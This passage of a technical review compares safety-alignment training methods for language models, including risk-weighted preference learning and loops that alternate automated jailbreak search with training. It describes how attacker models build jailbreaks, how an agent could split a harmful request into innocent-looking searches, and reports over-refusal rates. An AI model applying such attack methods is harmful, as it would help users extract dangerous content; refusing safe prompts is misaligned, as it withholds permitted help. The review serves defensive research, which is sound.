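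The risk measure therefore changes which answer the model should prefer, but doesn't give any prompt or pair more weight. Horwitz and colleagues also define versions that apply the risk measure across prompts, which is much closer to example weighting. These versions affect only the path training takes, not the ideal solution for each prompt.

Eight opponents is a small sample for estimating a tail, since CVaR over the worst eighth depends on only one of them. Most risk measures give biased estimates from small samples, and further training does not remove the bias.

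### Tail-to-average ratios

Horwitz and colleagues tested the models on four sets of held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF: 100 random ones, 100 where the helpfulness and safety labels conflict, 100 from the highest severity level and 136 from the lowest. Each model was compared with eight others, and won a comparison only if the judge preferred its answer and a separate cost model rated that answer less harmful. The tail-to-average ratio is the win rate on the worst quarter of prompts divided by the win rate on all of them. In training, the tail was instead defined over opponents.

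| Training | Random | Conflicting labels | Highest severity | Lowest severity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, one opponent | 55.6% | 58.9% | 75.7% | 72.0% | 65.6% |
| Entropic risk, strength 5 | 58.1% | 61.9% | 74.4% | 70.5% | 66.2% |
| Entropic risk, strength 10 | 61.9% | 64.4% | 78.4% | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| CVaR, worst quarter | 62.4% | 61.0% | 75.6% | 71.5% | 67.6% |
| CVaR, worst eighth | 58.5% | 59.9% | 75.3% | 70.6% | 66.1% |

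Only the strongest entropic version beat risk-neutral training on all four sets. The other three versions did slightly worse than risk-neutral training on both severity sets, so most of the benefit was on random prompts and prompts with conflicting labels.

On the worst eighth of the 100 random prompts, the strongest version won 37.1% of comparisons and the risk-neutral model won 27.1%. For the highest severity level, the win rates were 60.9% and 57.2%. The random-prompt result covers only 12 or 13 prompts, and the reported spreads on the random set, 9.5 and 12.3 points, are about as large as the 10-point gain.

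The baseline in these comparisons sampled one opponent at a time, while the risk-sensitive versions sampled eight. Horwitz and colleagues also trained risk-neutral models with eight opponents. They describe the results of these models on random prompts as largely indistinguishable from those of the risk-sensitive models, although the risk-sensitive models had safety win rates 1 to 3 points higher than their risk-neutral counterparts. The risk-sensitive models had a clearer advantage at the highest severity level.

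Even in that comparison, the versions differ in more than the risk measure. The risk-sensitive ones used batches with at least four examples from each severity group, and they drifted slightly further from the reference model.

The ratio can also mislead, because it rises when the average falls. For example, a model that wins 80% of comparisons overall and 52% in the tail has a ratio of 65%, while a model that wins 60% overall and 42% in the tail has a ratio of 70%, although it is worse on both measures. On random prompts, the risk-neutral models with eight opponents had some of the largest drops from average to tail, but also some of the highest averages.

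Horwitz and colleagues also break the ratios down by harm category. Risk-sensitive training gave ratios of at least 60% in most of the ten categories among the random prompts, and at least 64% in most of the 17 categories at the highest severity level. EGPO, a published risk-neutral model, had ratios of 6% to 66% on the random prompts and 26% to 55% at the highest severity level.

EGPO is a weak baseline, though. When Horwitz and colleagues retrained it, its average ratio across the four prompt sets rose from 28.5% to 62.5%. The categories are also small. If each prompt belongs to one category, 100 prompts in 17 categories average about six per category, so the worst quarter of a category is one or two prompts.

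### A direct test of severity weights

One arm of the same study did weight the training prompts by severity. Horwitz and colleagues gave safe answers and the three severity levels of Ji and colleagues fixed weights in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 8:

$$L=\frac{1}{15}\bigl(L_{\text{safe}}+2L_{\text{low}}+4L_{\text{medium}}+8L_{\text{high}}\bigr)$$

If each $L$ is the average loss of its group, the weight of a single example also depends on the size of its group. Horwitz and colleagues give an illustrative mix in which 60% of the data is safe and 5% is highly severe. One highly severe example would then count 96 times as much as one safe example, because its group has eight times the weight and a twelfth of the examples.

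Severity weighting did better than the risk-neutral baselines on the severity prompts, but its win rates against every opponent were a few points below those of the risk-sensitive games. The baselines did not use the severity-balanced batches, so part of the gain could come from training on severe prompts more regularly. Training with the same batches but equal weights (1:1:1:1) would separate the effect of the weights from that of the batches.

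None of the study's win rates measures over-refusal. A model could become safer on these prompts by refusing more requests of all kinds, although requiring the judge to also prefer its answer offers some protection against this.

### SafeDPO's fixed margin

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, use a simpler signal, a label that marks each answer as safe or unsafe. Besides swapping the answers where only the rejected one is safe, their method discards pairs in which both are unsafe. It then adds the same offset to every pair that contrasts a safe answer with an unsafe one:

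$$\ell_i=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta m_i-d_i\Delta\bigr)$$

The label $d_i$ is 1 if the chosen answer is safe and the rejected one is unsafe, and 0 if both are safe. With $\Delta=10$, a pair with $d_i=1$ keeps at least half its maximum gradient weight until the scaled margin reaches 10. Under plain DPO, the weight at that margin would be about 0.00005.

Kim and colleagues prove that the offset does not change the ideal solution. The ideal model never gives an unsafe answer, so its margins on mixed pairs are infinite and any finite offset is negligible. *BSO* therefore classes the offset as a heuristic addition. The offset can still matter in practice because training stops long before the margins become infinite.

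The main experiment used SafeDPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 pairs. The trained model gave harmless answers to about 97% of 3,000 test prompts according to a cost model, and to all of them according to GPT-4. For models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the share according to the cost model was between 95.5% and 97.9%.

Kim and colleagues trained models with margin offsets of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The share of harmless answers was high at all five settings, including 0. An offset of 50 reduced helpfulness. When they added the offset to ordinary DPO without editing the preference pairs, the resulting models were less safe than those trained with SafeDPO.

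Most of the improvement therefore came from editing the pairs. This is one of the few tests that change only the emphasis, and doing so had little effect. However, the margin had little room to raise the score, since the model was already close to the maximum without it.

Kim and colleagues also measured over-refusal on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, counting both partial and full refusals, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Safe RLHF, one of the baselines, uses reinforcement learning with separate models for helpfulness and harm.

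| Training | Safe prompts refused | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, only pairs with a safe chosen answer | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO gave the safest answers but refused 31 safe prompts, compared with 10 for DPO trained on harmlessness labels. Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the method's strict constraint, which aims to rule out unsafe answers completely. The comparison includes only one version of SafeDPO, so the effect of the margin can't be separated from that of editing the pairs. Running XSTest on models trained at each offset would separate them.

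In a separate human evaluation, five annotators rated answers to 100 questions. The average safety score rose from 0.43 before preference training to 0.943 after SafeDPO, while helpfulness fell from 0.868 to 0.499. Safe RLHF had nearly the same scores as SafeDPO. But GPT-4 rated SafeDPO the most helpful method. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 rates safer answers higher even when asked only about helpfulness.

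### Cat-DPO's margin for each harm category

*Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) gives each harm category its own margin, which grows while the model still produces unsafe answers in that category and shrinks once it has learned to avoid them. A fixed margin is the same for all unsafe answers, so it puts no more emphasis on categories where the model still fails than on those it has already learned.

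An offset $\Delta_c$ for category $c$ thus takes the place of SafeDPO's fixed $\Delta$. One simple rule that behaves in this way compares the current unsafe rate $u_c$ with a target $u^\star$ at regular intervals:

$$\Delta_c\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \Delta_c+k(u_c-u^\star)\bigr)$$

For example, with a target of 5% and $k=10$, if the model gives unsafe answers to 25% of prompts about poisons, that category's offset rises by 2 at each update. If the rate for insults is 3%, that offset falls by 0.2, or stays at 0 if it is already there. Measuring failure rates throughout training keeps the emphasis up to date, unlike using a risk score computed once before training.

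The adaptive margin depends on how often the model fails, not on how much damage a failure would do. If the model failed equally often on insults and poisons, both categories would get the same margin. A developer could account for severity by setting a lower target for the more dangerous category.

Yang and colleagues compared Cat-DPO with six other preference-learning methods on two models. They report higher overall helpfulness and harmlessness, less variation in safety between categories, and a smaller gap between the best and worst category. We would expect this pattern if the margins help the weak categories. An experiment could test whether the targeting matters by assigning the same margins to randomly chosen categories, or by using a uniform margin of the same average size.

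Yang and colleagues' method scores 77.5 for compliance on XSTest. Finding out whether the category margins cause extra refusals requires comparing this score with plain DPO's on the same model.

### Training on the worst outcomes

Reinforcement learning can emphasise risk without any severity labels, by scoring the model's own answers and concentrating on the lowest scores. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) adapt RLHF in this way. If $R_i$ is the total reward for answer $i$ and $\hat q_\alpha$ is the reward that marks off the worst fraction $\alpha$ of a batch, the basic update is

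$$\hat g=\frac{1}{\alpha B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}[R_i\le\hat q_\alpha]\,(R_i-\hat q_\alpha)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

$B$ is the number of answers in the batch, and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 for answers in the tail and 0 for the rest. The full formula also corrects for how the method samples the batch.

With 20 answers and $\alpha=0.2$, only the worst four are in the tail. If their rewards are −4, −3, −2.5 and −2, the threshold is −2, and subtracting it from each reward gives factors of −2, −1, −0.5 and 0. The update makes the first three answers less probable. The other 17 contribute nothing to it, so it never directly makes a good answer more probable.

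Chaudhary and colleagues start with a model already fine-tuned on good examples. They train on the full batch at first, then gradually reduce it to the worst fraction. Because each batch mixes different prompts, those that tend to draw toxic text make up most of that fraction. The method therefore resembles weighting prompts by risk, except that the weights change with every batch.

The experiments used GPT-2 and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and internet comments without toxicity. Risk-averse training gave better scores overall than ordinary RLHF, especially on the riskiest prompts.

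In these tasks, the models only continue text and an automatic classifier rates the tone, so the results don't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. In one example, a review begins by calling a television film horrendous, cheap and boring. The risk-averse model continues by praising the film as a good comedy, which raises the score from −2.92 to +0.29.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that a user can set to different levels of caution. The model receives a risk level $\alpha$ along with each prompt and learns to maximise

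$$\mathbb E_{\alpha}\,\mathbb E_{x}\bigl[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\bigl(G(x,Y;\alpha)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $G$ is the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. CVaR here covers the worst answers to each prompt separately, and the outer average counts all prompts equally. A dangerous prompt therefore gets no extra weight in the objective. A second small network predicts the tail threshold for each prompt and risk level.

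For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained separate models with the risk-averse method of Chaudhary and colleagues, each at a single risk level. Only the risk level differs between these models, so they are a useful test of emphasizing the tail. The table gives average scores on the worst 20% and worst 80% of outcomes for Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters. Higher scores are better.

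| Fraction used in training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 30% | 7.01 | 9.12 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Worst 70% | 5.47 | 9.16 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

On film reviews, more emphasis on the tail improved the worst outcomes but lowered the broader average, which is the usual trade-off. The standard deviations were about 0.25, so the trend is only suggestive. The safety task had no such trade-off. Training on the worst 10% gave by far the best tail score, and its average over the worst 80% was as good as almost any other version's. The standard deviations were about 0.2, much smaller than the differences in the tail.

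Emphasising the tail may have no downside on safety data. But the score measures only how harmful an answer is, so a model that gave the same bland, safe reply to every prompt would do well in both safety columns. Liu and colleagues do not score helpfulness on this task, and they do not measure over-refusal. The comparison also has no version trained on the ordinary average, since even the last row leaves out the best 10% of outcomes.

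The same cost model was used to train and score the models. Gemma 4, a second judge, also rated the adjustable model safer than the untrained one, but was not used to compare tail training with average training.

At four risk levels it had not seen in training, the adjustable model came within 0.04 points of models trained separately for each level on the safety task. It needed about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time than a model with one fixed level. A developer could therefore use a cautious setting for medical advice and a looser one for fiction.

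In reinforcement learning, the worst outcomes are answers that a reward model scores low, but with fixed preference pairs, the highest losses may come from wrong labels. *CompassDPO* (2026) therefore does the opposite of risk weighting. It monitors the margins during training and limits the influence of pairs with high losses.

### Rewards that depend on the prompt

RAPO, a reinforcement learning method from February 2026, rewards safety reasoning in proportion to the complexity of the prompt. A request for a dangerous recipe, for example, needs more analysis when it is hidden in a long role-play than when it is stated plainly. Although RAPO's reward depends on risk, it changes which answers to a prompt count as good, rather than how strongly the model learns from that prompt, as an example weight would.

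Some reinforcement learning algorithms make the difference especially clear, because they score each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt:

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\bar r}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward for answer $j$, and $\bar r$ and $\mathrm{sd}(r)$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a model writes four answers to the question about which cleaning products to mix. Two are dangerous and have a reward of 0. The other two are refusals, one that explains the danger and one that is a single line, and both have a reward of 1. The relative scores are −1, −1, 1 and 1.

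Doubling every reward for this prompt leaves the scores unchanged, because the average and the standard deviation double too. An example weight of 2 would double all four scores. If the reward also depends on reasoning, and the one-line refusal gets only 0.4, the scores become about −0.86, −0.86, 1.59 and 0.12. The model now learns mainly to explain the danger. No example weight could have achieved this with the original rewards, because a weight multiplies all four scores by the same number.

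*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* also varies the reward by prompt. Its reward model rates the safety, usefulness and honesty of the reasoning and the final answer. The reward prioritises safety on harmful prompts and takes all three ratings into account on benign ones. The method penalises drift from the reference model only on benign prompts. This resembles an example weight of 1 for benign prompts and 0 for harmful ones, but it applies to the penalty rather than the safety reward.

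### Weights inside a preference pair

Several methods have "weighted" or "balanced" in their names but adjust the parts of a pair rather than its total influence. The shift $s(y)$ in the DPO margin is a sum over tokens, so a developer can give some tokens more weight:

$$s_a(y)=\sum_t a_t\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr]$$

If $a_t$ is 3 for the first words of every refusal and 1 elsewhere, training emphasizes how refusals begin. The emphasis is the same for the birthday card and the cleaning products, so the more dangerous request gets no priority.

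Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) weight the reasoning and the final answer separately in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*. They argue that models remain vulnerable to disguised harmful requests because models often refuse without reasoning about the harm. B-DPO, the balanced method of Zhao, Wang and colleagues, addresses a different problem, that models may learn one response in a preference pair better than the other.

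*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai et al., 2025) presents W-DOOR, which uses a reward to weight individual refusal tokens. W-DOOR builds on a method that replaces the DPO objective with two others, one that trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer and one that makes it unlearn harmful knowledge. The paper reports much greater resistance to many jailbreaks, but a gain over DPO could come from either objective as well as from the token weights.

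Such results can show that DPO handles refusals poorly, but they provide little evidence about whether a preference pair about poisons should get more weight than one about insults.

### What each trial varied

A trial isolates the effect of emphasizing risky cases if the versions it compares use the same data, model and training method and differ only in that emphasis. The table shows which of the trials above meet this standard.

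| Trial | What varied | Does it isolate the emphasis? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference games against one-opponent baseline | Risk measure, number of opponents, batch composition | No |
| Preference games against eight-opponent baseline | Risk measure, batch composition | Partly |
| Severity weights of 1 : 2 : 4 : 8 | Group weights, batch composition | Partly |
| SafeDPO against other methods | Pair editing, margin, sometimes the whole training method | No |
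| SafeDPO with different offsets | Size of the margin | Yes, but safety was already near its maximum |
| Cat-DPO against six other methods | Adaptive category margins and other parts of the loss | Not without a matched uniform margin |
| Risk-averse training against ordinary RLHF | Tail selection, gradual reduction of the batch | Largely, but on text continuation rather than refusals |
| Risk-averse training at five risk levels | Size of the tail | Yes, but with no version trained on the average |
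| Risk-conditioned model against separate models | Shared parameters, method of estimating the tail | No, it tests adjustability |
| RAPO | Reward for safety reasoning | No, it changes which answers count as good |
| Alignment-Weighted DPO, W-DOOR and B-DPO | Emphasis on tokens, parts or sides of an answer | No, the weights do not rank examples by risk |

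## Trials that alternate adversarial search with training

Most of the trials so far began with a fixed dataset. A developer can instead attack the target model, train it on the failures, and attack it again. This loop gives extra emphasis to risky prompts even if every pair has an example weight of 1, so it is hard to tell what an explicit weight would add.

### How a loop emphasises risk with equal weights

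In each round, an attacking model writes prompts, the target answers each one several times, and a judge labels the answers. The developer then pairs a safe answer with a harmful answer to the same prompt and trains the target on these pairs, often with plain DPO. The next round attacks the newly trained target, so its labels reflect the target's current behavior, unlike a risk score assigned before training.

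A prompt can supply a pair only if the target gave at least one answer of each kind. If its harmful rate is $p$ and the target answers $m$ times, the chance of this is

$$1-p^m-(1-p)^m$$

The table gives the result for five answers.

| Harmful rate | 0% | 2% | 20% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of supplying a pair | 0% | 10% | 67% | 94% | 41% | 0% |

For prompts that rarely fail, the chance of supplying a pair is close to $mp$, so the loop weights them almost in proportion to their harmful rates. A prompt that fails 20% of the time is seven times as likely to supply a pair as one that fails 2% of the time. Prompts that always fail drop out unless the developer gets a safe answer from elsewhere, because the target never writes one.

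This effect is multiplied when the attacker writes more prompts on some topics than on others. If it writes 30 versions of a question about poisons and three versions of an insult, and the model fails on all of them equally often, training puts ten times as much emphasis on poisons as on insults. Severity doesn't affect this emphasis unless the developer builds it into the search.

### Three rounds of attack and training

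*SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) alternated adversarial search with training for three rounds. The target was a version of Llama-3-8B that could follow instructions but had no extra safety training. In each round, the attacker wrote five prompts from each of 5,000 seeds, the target answered every prompt five times, and a classifier labeled the 125,000 answers. The target trained on about 2,000 of the resulting pairs, along with 7,000 pairs of general data in the first round and 14,000 in each later round. The attacker also trained with DPO, using successful attacks as the chosen outputs and failed ones as the rejected outputs.

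On a fixed test set of about 2,000 prompts, attack success fell from 62.2% to 21.4% after one round, 11.0% after two and 7.0% after three. Diao and colleagues also tested every version of the attacker against every version of the target.

| Attacker | Starting target | Target after round 1 | Target after round 2 | Target after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting attacker | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
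| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The starting attacker almost never succeeded against the final target, but the final attacker still succeeded 74% of the time, more often than the starting attacker had against a target with no safety training. Three rounds of training had fixed many of the failures found in the loop, but the attacker could still find new ones.

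To test whether the repetition mattered, Diao and colleagues trained the starting model on the data from all three rounds in a single update. Attacks from the fixed test set succeeded against this model 26.8% of the time, compared with 7.0% after training in rounds and 21.4% after round 1 alone, which used less than a quarter of the data. The later pairs contain answers from later, safer versions of the target, so they may not correct what the starting model does wrong. The combined data also had a smaller share of safety pairs, about 15% instead of 22%. The pairs had equal weights in both versions, so the comparison tests timing rather than weighting. Training in rounds gives the target fresh pairs and a new reference model each time.

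The rejected answers also made a large difference. When Diao and colleagues used the first round's data for supervised fine-tuning, which leaves out the rejected answers, attacks succeeded 67.9% of the time, slightly more often than before training.

### When the reward model has the same weakness

Alternating adversarial search with training can only correct failures that are detected. In RLHF, the reward model detects them, and it may fail on the same prompts as the target model. If it gives a high reward to a dangerous recipe, training on that prompt makes the recipe more likely, and giving the prompt extra weight speeds up that increase.

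Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, attack the reward model and the target model at once. A language model with its refusal behaviour removed builds each attack from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, such as a forensics expert who wants a fake video for a courtroom demonstration. It also writes one harmful and one safe answer, which the reward model scores. The target writes its own answer, and a judge rates it from 0 (safe) to 5. Liang and colleagues first retrain the reward model on the cases it scored wrongly, then use it to train the target by reinforcement learning on the prompts where the target failed. Both stages include general data and harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

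The search gradually concentrates on the attack parts that work. Each part has a sampling weight $v$, and after a successful attack the weights of its parts grow:

$$v\leftarrow\min\Bigl(v\Bigl[1+0.2\,\frac{s_J}{5}+0.2\min\Bigl(\frac{s_R}{40},1\Bigr)\Bigr],\ 0.15\Bigr)$$

Here $s_J$ is the judge's rating and $s_R$ is the reward model's score for the harmful answer. An attack with a judge's rating of 5 and a reward model score of 20 raises a persona's weight from 0.05 to 0.065. The program then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The increase resembles a risk score because it grows with the harmfulness of the answer and the size of the reward model's mistake. But it affects which prompts the search generates next, not how much each example counts in training.

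The target model, Qwen3-1.7B, gave unsafe answers to 5% of HarmBench prompts after training on 4,000 samples from the search. After the same two-stage procedure with 10,800 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, it gave unsafe answers to 12%. The two trained versions refused 10% and 9% of the safe prompts in XSTest, respectively. Much of the gain came from repairing the reward model. Repairing both the target and the reward model with 2,000 samples reduced unsafe answers to 9%, whereas training on 3,000 successful attacks with the original reward model left them at 14%.

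A second search found failures in 4.3% of its attempts, down from 63.5% in the first. Differences between the attackers probably explain much of the contrast with the 74% in SEAS. The ARES search can only recombine a fixed list of parts, while Diao and colleagues retrained their attacker in every round. Liang and colleagues did not train on the remaining failures. They describe many as ambiguous and expect that eliminating them would make the target refuse too much.

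### Does it help to aim the search?

If emphasizing risk helps, a search that concentrates on the target model's weaknesses should produce better training data than one that does not. ARES and three other systems, which work quite differently, allow some version of this comparison.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGame, a method that trains the attacker and the target at the same time. The attacker rewrites each harmful or harmless request in two ways. The target answers each version twice, and a judge picks the better of the two answers. The better answer to a harmful request is the one that steers the user toward safe information on a related subject, and the better answer to a harmless request is the more helpful one. The target trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

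In AdvGame, the attacker is trained to elicit compliance with harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. Paulus and colleagues did not reward it for every bad answer from the target, because it could then earn reward by making the target write gibberish. AdvGame also uses pairs in which both answers are acceptable, so its emphasis on risk comes from the attacker learning which prompts the target handles badly.

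*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) alternates between its attacker and defender models, updating one for ten steps before switching to the other. Its reinforcement learning algorithm scores answers relative to one another, so an objective has no effect on an update if all the answers to it earn the same reward. This filters out uninformative cases, much as the pairing rule in SEAS does.

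*COMPASS* covers AI agents that answer questions by searching a document collection in several steps. Such an agent can break a harmful request into searches that look innocent. For the wifi request, it might first look up which router the internet provider supplies. It might then search for how that router's factory password is made, which is the first unsafe step, and combine the results into instructions.

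To find such paths, a tree search repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

$$Q+1.8\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

$Q$ is another model's estimate of how promising the branch is as an attack, $n$ is the number of visits to the branch, and $N$ is the number of visits to the point where it begins. If $N$ is 20, a branch with a $Q$ of 0.8 and 12 visits scores 1.7, while one with a $Q$ of 0.4 and 2 visits scores 2.6, so the search tries the less-visited branch next.

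On each path that ends in a successful attack, the method selects the first step with a risk of at least 0.7, later risky steps, and the final answer. It also selects near misses, which are steps that looked dangerous on paths that ended safely. Each of these becomes a preference pair. The prompt is everything up to that point, the rejected answer is the risky action, and the chosen answer is a safer action that the model writes when asked to reconsider. The pairs have equal weights, so the search scores are used only to choose which steps to include. The process runs once and does not attack the trained agent again to get more data.

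The table compares each system with a version whose search was less focused on the target's weaknesses.

| System | Less focused search | More focused search | Measure | Less focused | More focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | Attack parts drawn evenly | Successful parts drawn more often | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | 12% | 5% |
| AdvGame | Attacker learns only the output format | Attacker learns to attack | Attack success, WildJailbreak | 16.6% | 8.5% |
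| COMPASS | Random paths | Guided tree search | Harmful answers, three benchmarks | 28.1% | 18.0% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Attacker starts untrained | Attacker starts with training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | 32.1% | 21.8% |

The more focused search gave a safer model every time, with about a third to three-fifths fewer failures. In ARES, the model trained on evenly drawn attacks did no better on HarmBench than the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, so at least on this test, the advantage of attacking the target came entirely from concentrating on the attacks that worked.

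These gains are less certain than they look in the table. On HarmBench, training AdvGame's attacker barely changed the attack success rate, which was 4.7% with training and 5.1% without. Only Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated their comparison, using three random seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was 16.9 points with the untrained attacker and 5.4 with the trained one, so the 10-point difference is about as large as its standard error.

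Other details of training can matter more than the attacker. In AdvGame, a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions writes the training answers. Attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5% when Paulus and colleagues used the current version instead, and from 8.5% to 30.8% when the judge scored answers one at a time rather than in pairs. Comparing two whole systems therefore can't show whether emphasis on risk caused the difference between them.

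Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their focused attacker settled on a few ways of framing a request, and they suspect that this left the target weak against unfamiliar attacks. Collections of older jailbreak prompts still succeeded 24% of the time against their safest target. Side effects vary across trials. AdvGame cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, but the model's compliance with harmless prompts written like attacks also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%.

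All four comparisons change which prompts the target model trains on, and some may also change how many failures it trains on. A search for new weaknesses can add prompts that were missing from the data, which reweighting can't do. The benefit of a focused search therefore doesn't show that weighting an existing set of pairs by risk would also help.

The pairs from a search may be useful for more than one model. COMPASS built its pairs by attacking a Qwen agent. Training on them reduced that agent's average harmful rate from 52.1% to 18.0%, and a Llama agent's from 27.3% to 14.6%. Mitra's evolved attacks mostly failed on other generations of Gemma, but a prompt that fails as an attack can still be useful for training.

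### Removing risk from the prompt

A risk score can also change the content of a training example. Pan, Tian and colleagues argue in *WALKSAFE* that a harmful prompt often contains harmless parts that a model could still help with. Their method breaks each prompt into relations between things, such as "someone consults hydrogen" and "hydrogen can be explosive". Together these two relations could suggest an interest in making explosives, though neither is alarming alone.

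A classifier gives each relation a risk $r$ between 0 and 1. The relations form a graph, and a random walk follows each one with a probability based on $1-r$. The method multiplies each relation's risk by how often the walk used it, deletes the relation with the highest product, and repeats until the remaining risk is low enough. It then writes a safer prompt from the remaining relations. The model first learns from good answers to the safer prompts. A reinforcement learning stage then compares the model's answers to the original prompts with its answers to the safer versions.

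If the walk used each relation exactly in proportion to $1-r$, the product would be proportional to $r(1-r)$, which is highest at a risk of 0.5. A relation with a risk of 0.5 would get 0.25 and one with a risk of 0.9 only 0.09, so the method would delete the first before the second, even though the second is riskier. In a real graph, the number of visits also depends on how the relations connect.

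In the experiments, the average toxicity score of answers from Llama-3.2-3B fell from 11.2 to 3.3. When a simple risk threshold replaced the walk, the score was 6.6. These scores measure offensive language, such as insults and threats, so a politely written recipe for a toxic gas could get a low score. The risk scores depend only on the wording of the prompts, so they are the same for every target model. Pan and colleagues therefore tested a way of rewriting the training data, rather than searching for a particular model's failures or weighting its loss.

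### Sampling the model's own rare bad answers

Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model writes it. As training succeeds, the model writes fewer bad answers, so the rarest failures get almost no direct correction. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePULSe, a method that trains a second model to write the bad answers the first model might give. RePULSe searches for bad answers to given prompts rather than for prompts that elicit them.

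The second model tries to imitate a distribution that favours answers with low rewards but also takes into account how likely the target is to write them:

$$\tau(y\mid x)\propto\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda r(x,y)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the distribution favours bad answers. Suppose the target gives a dangerous answer to the cleaning-products question 0.1% of the time, with a reward of −6, and otherwise gives a safe answer with a reward of 0. With $\lambda=1$, the dangerous answer has a weight of $0.001\times e^{6}\approx0.40$ and the safe one a weight of 0.999, so the dangerous answer makes up 29% of $\tau$. Ten samples from $\tau$ would include about three dangerous answers on average, compared with a 1% chance of getting any in ten samples from the target.

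RePULSe adds a term to the ordinary training loss that pushes down the probability of answers from $\tau$. For one prompt, the gradient of this term is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\tau}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]=\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[e^{-\lambda r(x,y)}\bigr]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. The right-hand side is $\alpha\lambda$ times the gradient of entropic risk, with the negative reward as the loss. The emphasis on each bad answer therefore follows from a definite objective, whereas a product of a harmful rate and a severity rating depends on the numbers the developer chose for the ratings.

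The term also weights prompts implicitly. If every answer to a prompt has the same reward, $\tau$ equals the target's own distribution and the average push is zero. The push is strong when a few answers are much worse than the rest.

The second model only approximates $\tau$, so Zhao and colleagues correct for the mismatch with importance weights. Each sampled answer $y_k$ gets a weight of

$$w_k\propto\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda r(x,y_k)}}{q(y_k\mid x)}$$

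where $q$ is the probability that the second model writes it. The weights for each prompt add up to 1. If the second model wrote the dangerous answer half the time, the weights would bring its share back down to about 29%.

In a small demonstration, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which let them calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly and then made little further progress, while RePULSe kept lowering it with almost the same average reward.

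They then trained models with 135 million parameters (ten random seeds) and 1 billion parameters (five seeds) on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. One control used the same distribution $\tau$ but drew its samples from the target itself, so comparing RePULSe with it isolates the benefit of learning where the bad answers are. Zhao and colleagues see the risk-averse method of Chaudhary and colleagues as similar to this control, because it too relies on the target to generate its own worst answers. At low rates of bad answers, RePULSe offered a better trade-off between that rate and average reward than either the control or ordinary training.

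Every method had the same number of samples, but RePULSe used half of them for the second model, so the target model got half as many updates. This worked when training was close to finished. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, training took longer, and ordinary methods did better with their twice as many updates.

In these experiments, a bad answer is one that scores below a threshold on the reward model used in training, so any harm that the reward model misses is not counted. The experiments also use reinforcement learning, so the benefit may not carry over to DPO on fixed pairs, where the model never samples new answers. The main results cover average reward and bad answers, but not refusals of harmless requests.

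### The missing comparison

Developers already use search scores in several ways. In CART, Zhang and colleagues use them to sort failures into four priority classes for review. ARES uses them to steer the search, and COMPASS uses them to select steps. Another method uses them to weight the preference loss of an attack generator. But literature searches have found no trial that multiplies the target model's preference loss by a search-derived risk score and compares the result with equal weights on the same pairs.

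A developer could run this trial on the kind of data that one round of SEAS produces. They would build, say, 10,000 pairs from one search, use fresh answers to estimate how often each prompt draws a harmful one, and then turn the resulting risk scores into example weights. Each version of the model would start from the same checkpoint and train for the same number of steps.

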